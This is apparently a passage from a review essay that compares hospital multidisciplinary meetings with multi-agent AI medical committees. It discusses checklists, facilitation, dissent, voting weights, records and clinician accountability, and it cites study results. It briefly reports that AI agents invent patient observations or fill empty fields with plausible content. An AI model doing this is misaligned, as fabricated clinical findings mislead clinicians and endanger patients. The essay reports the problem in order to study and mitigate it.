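Hospital team meetings need better preparation. In the Royal College of Radiologists' survey, 44% of staff complained of referral forms with too little detail and 40% of missing pathology results. A checklist helps busy people remember what to look for. It also gives a coordinator or junior doctor a reason to stop the meeting and say that something is missing, which they might not otherwise dare to do.

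The nearest equivalent in AI committees is a fixed form. *TeamMedAgents* (Mishra, Arvan and Zalake, 2026) includes an option that gives every agent the same written account of the case's aims, the criteria for a good answer and each member's expertise. With only this option switched on, a team of GPT-4o agents answered 84% of one set of broad medical questions correctly, compared with 75% for a single agent. On another set, the team scored 69% and the single agent 67%. Mishra and colleagues did not report results for the same team with every option switched off, so some of the gain may come from having several agents.

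A form can tell a model what to look for, as it does for a doctor. But if the box for other illnesses is empty, a doctor can phone the ward, while a model may fill it with something plausible. In their audit, Zhu and colleagues found agents inventing observations even when they had the whole case. The form should therefore allow "not recorded" as an answer, and ordinary software should stop the process while an essential box is empty. Arang and colleagues' team had a similar rule that a case could not count as routine if a scan or tissue report was missing.

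None of the AI studies in this section compares how a committee handles incomplete files with and without a checklist. The experiment suggested earlier, which removes facts from some files, could easily include this comparison.

### A neutral chair

Hospital staff want better chairing, but there is little evidence on what training a chair achieves. Al-Hammouri and colleagues suggest choosing team leads by competitive interview. The Victorian Department of Health's *MDM Quality Framework Implementation Audit Project* (2024) covers leadership as one of the Australian state's standards for cancer meetings. The observational studies described earlier found weak chairing in Hamburg and, in London, slightly weaker chairing when the surgeon talked more. Neither study can show what would happen if someone else chaired the meetings.

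In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tested neutral facilitation in a large randomised experiment, though with online volunteers rather than doctors. Groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. With each good fact counted as +1 and each bad one as −1, the best city, Eldoron, scored 6 and the runner-up, Myloria, scored 2. But the task was a hidden profile, in which each member saw only some of the facts, and those favoured Myloria.

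Some of the 281 groups had no help, and some saw a message telling them to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth volunteer or GPT-4o. The facilitators had no information about the cities. Their job was to hear from everyone and keep track of the pros and cons.

| | No help | Message | Human facilitator | GPT-4o facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
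| The facts that came up favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups facilitated by GPT-4o brought up 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, probably because it called on quiet members by name. About two-thirds of its messages addressed someone directly, compared with a quarter of the human facilitators' messages. But the groups did not make better choices. The differences in the bottom row could easily be due to chance, and the experiment was not designed to detect small differences.

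The middle row suggests why. Even without help, 60% of groups had heard enough to prefer Eldoron, but only about half that many chose it. People gave more weight to what they heard about Myloria, the city they already liked. A facilitator who only collects facts can't fix that. The human facilitators were also ordinary volunteers, so the result is weak evidence of how a trained chair who knows the team would do.

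A neutral facilitator might do more for an AI committee than for these groups. The agents in Li and colleagues' HiddenBench experiments usually chose well once they had all the facts, so their main difficulty was sharing them. The rule-based controller in *Consilience* already does a job similar to a facilitator's.

Mishra and colleagues' leader breaks the problem into parts and guides the discussion, but it also votes, and its vote counts one and a half times. In a team of three, the specialists' votes also carry weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 according to how relevant their fields are. If the most relevant specialist leads and the weights multiply, the leader has 0.75 against 0.5 for the other two together, so it can outvote both. A surgeon who chairs the meeting and also argues the case is in roughly the same position.

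Mishra and colleagues tested leadership separately from two other mechanisms. In "mutual monitoring", agents review one another's reasoning for errors. In "mutual trust", an agent's influence rises or falls with the quality of its reasoning and its agreement with the emerging consensus. They tested each mechanism on 50 questions from each dataset, with three runs, using GPT-4o.

| Accuracy | Research abstracts (PubMedQA) | Diagnosis (DDXPlus) | Pathology images (PathVQA) | Other medical images (PMC-VQA) |
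|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 61.5% | 70.3% | 57.9% | 49.0% |
| Leadership | 71.6% | 76.0% | 69.3% | 45.3% |
| Mutual monitoring | 73.3% | 81.0% | 73.3% | 54.0% |
| Mutual trust | 72.6% | 81.5% | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| All mechanisms together | 69.3% | 77.5% | 74.7% | 43.3% |

Leadership ranks last of the three mechanisms in every column, and on the last dataset the team with a leader did worse than a single agent. Each run had 50 questions, so one question is worth two percentage points, and many of these gaps amount to only a question or two. Still, the results give no reason to think that AI committees need a stronger leader. Turning on every mechanism at once did worse than monitoring alone on three of the four datasets.

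The scores for the best combinations look better, but Mishra and colleagues chose those combinations after seeing which mechanisms worked on each dataset. They would need to test the combinations on new questions to show that the choice holds up. A fairer test of neutral chairing would use the same agents in three setups, one where the leader has a weighted vote, one where the leader has no vote, and one with no leader.

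### Dissent and independent first opinions

A meeting can protect disagreement by asking somebody to argue against the plan, but people seem to respond less to a colleague who is playing a part. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that people who faced a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than those who faced a devil's advocate. Hospitals would therefore do better to find out who really disagrees, for example by having members write down their opinions before anybody speaks.

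In an AI committee, an agent that dissents because its prompt tells it to is always playing a role. Wang and colleagues (2025) propose such an agent for medical committees in *Silence is Not Consensus*. Their "Catfish Agent" challenges the other agents when they agree too readily, and adjusts its interventions to the difficulty of the case. Wang and colleagues report better accuracy than other systems on a range of medical benchmarks.

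Lu and colleagues' comparison suggests that the benefit depends on the model. One method they tested against CAMP adds a critic that challenges a first answer. The table gives the share of patients for whom each method judged every diagnosis correctly.

| | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 44.3% | 60.5% | 49.6% |
| First answer plus critic | 57.2% | 47.5% | 65.5% |
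| Majority vote, identical prompts | 66.6% | 58.6% | 58.1% |

The critic helped two models a great deal but lowered the third's score by 13 points. An assigned dissenter in HiddenBench also helped one model and hurt another. We should expect such mixed results from an agent that has to object whether or not the others are right. Suppose a committee starts with the right answer in 80 of 100 cases and the critic persuades it to abandon a tenth of those, or eight. The critic then has to correct at least eight of the 20 wrong answers to avoid lowering the committee's accuracy.

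Collecting independent first opinions looks like the safer reform. It is also easier in software than in a hospital, because a developer can withhold each model's answer from the others, while doctors who work together have often discussed a patient before the meeting. The difficulty comes when the system combines the opinions.

Han, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Medical Decision Consensus Matrix System*, show how a system can record dissent carefully and then suppress it. Seven agents score seven kinds of cancer treatment, and each lists its concerns, such as a risk to the heart. The system multiplies an agent's scores by its stated confidence and by

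1 / (1 + ln(1 + *n*))

where *n* is the number of concerns. An agent with no concerns keeps its full weight. One concern reduces the weight to 59% and three reduce it to 42%. An agent that notices the patient's weak heart therefore has less influence than one that overlooks it.

If the agents' rankings still differ too much, the system prompts the agents furthest from the average to reconsider. Han and colleagues report that 89.3% of cases reached consensus, but a system that asks only outliers to reconsider will tend to produce agreement whether or not the outliers were wrong. Asking the majority to respond to the outliers' concerns would make the disagreement useful.

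When votes conflict in CAMP, the attending agent compares the arguments and can side with the minority. Lu and colleagues describe cases in which it restored a correct diagnosis that most specialists had rejected, though these examples can't show how often it overrules a correct majority. But CAMP ignores a minority when abstentions outnumber votes. Suppose two of three specialists abstain because a diagnosis is outside their field, and the third, a vascular specialist, votes to keep it. The system then returns to the attending agent's first judgement and discards the opinion of the only specialist labelled as an expert in the relevant field. That may not matter much if all the agents use one model, but it would if the vascular specialist were a better model or had its own evidence.

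Developers can also hide who said what. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity Bias in Multi-Agent Debate via Anonymization* by removing the labels that let an agent tell its own earlier answer from another's. They found that agents gave too much weight to others' answers more often than to their own. Hiding who said what would be hard to do in a hospital meeting, where everyone knows the surgeon's voice, but it is easy in a committee of copies.

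### Records, patients and follow-up

After studying twelve teams, Raine and colleagues worked with a panel to agree recommendations for better meetings, including recording the name of the person who will carry out each decision. This modest reform deals with the confusion they had seen in the mental health teams. NHS England's quarterly audit goes further for patients on standard treatments by checking whether the plan went ahead and, if not, why it changed.

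AI committees keep far more detailed records than hospitals do. CAMP stores each specialist's vote, confidence and reasons, and a quotation from the patient's notes. Han and colleagues' system adds citations to guidelines and research, with the time of each step. Software can check automatically that a quotation appears in the notes, which would catch some invented observations, but it can't check whether the quotation influenced the vote.

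These records would also allow a better audit than hospitals can do. A hospital team that re-examines an old case can't repeat the original meeting, because people remember what happened to the patient. A developer can run the stored case again with one specialist removed, or send an "easy" case through the full committee, and see whether the recommendation changes. For this to work, the stored file must contain only what was known when the case was first decided.

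Patient input is much harder to copy. Some staff in the Royal College of Radiologists' survey complained that nobody in the meeting represents the patient's interests, and others wanted the doctor who refers a case to attend. Han and colleagues include a "patient advocate" agent, a nurse and a psychologist, but no surgeon or pathologist, although surgery is one of the seven treatments. Like the "nurse" agent described earlier, the advocate can't report wishes that nobody has written down.

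The reform can therefore carry over to an AI committee only if the software sends a question back to a person. The committee could hold its recommendation until a nurse or doctor has discussed the main options with the patient and entered the answer. None of the systems in this section was tested with patients who could answer such a question, so these studies don't show whether asking it would improve the recommendations.

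### What a log can't supply

A complete log can show that the radiology agent objected and that the synthesiser ignored it, but it does not make anybody responsible. The clinician responsible for a hospital patient knows beforehand that they may have to explain the decision to the family or to a court. An agent that signs a report as "lead physician" faces no consequences if the report is wrong.

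A hospital that uses an AI committee needs a named clinician who accepts or rejects each recommendation. It also needs somebody responsible for the whole system, who reads the audits and has the power to switch it off. The clinician should have enough time to disagree. If one doctor has to approve 60 unanimous reports in an hour, the patient will not get a second opinion, even though the doctor who signed can be blamed.

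Follow-up raises a similar problem. A surgeon whose patient never recovers from a major operation may be more careful with the next frail patient, but a language model learns nothing from the outcome unless somebody records it and feeds it back. Xiang and colleagues' agents and MDTeamGPT both keep a memory from one case to the next. However, MDTeamGPT learns from an answer key, which most treatment decisions never get, and an operation may still have been the best choice even if the patient dies afterward.

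Doctors face the same uncertainty, and they often draw the wrong lesson from one memorable patient. An AI committee could in principle do better, because it can draw on thousands of outcomes without giving too much weight to the latest one. To test this, researchers could give one version of a committee the outcomes of its past recommendations, withhold them from another, and compare the two on later patients. The results would take months or years, and a clinician would have to remain responsible for the patients in the meantime.
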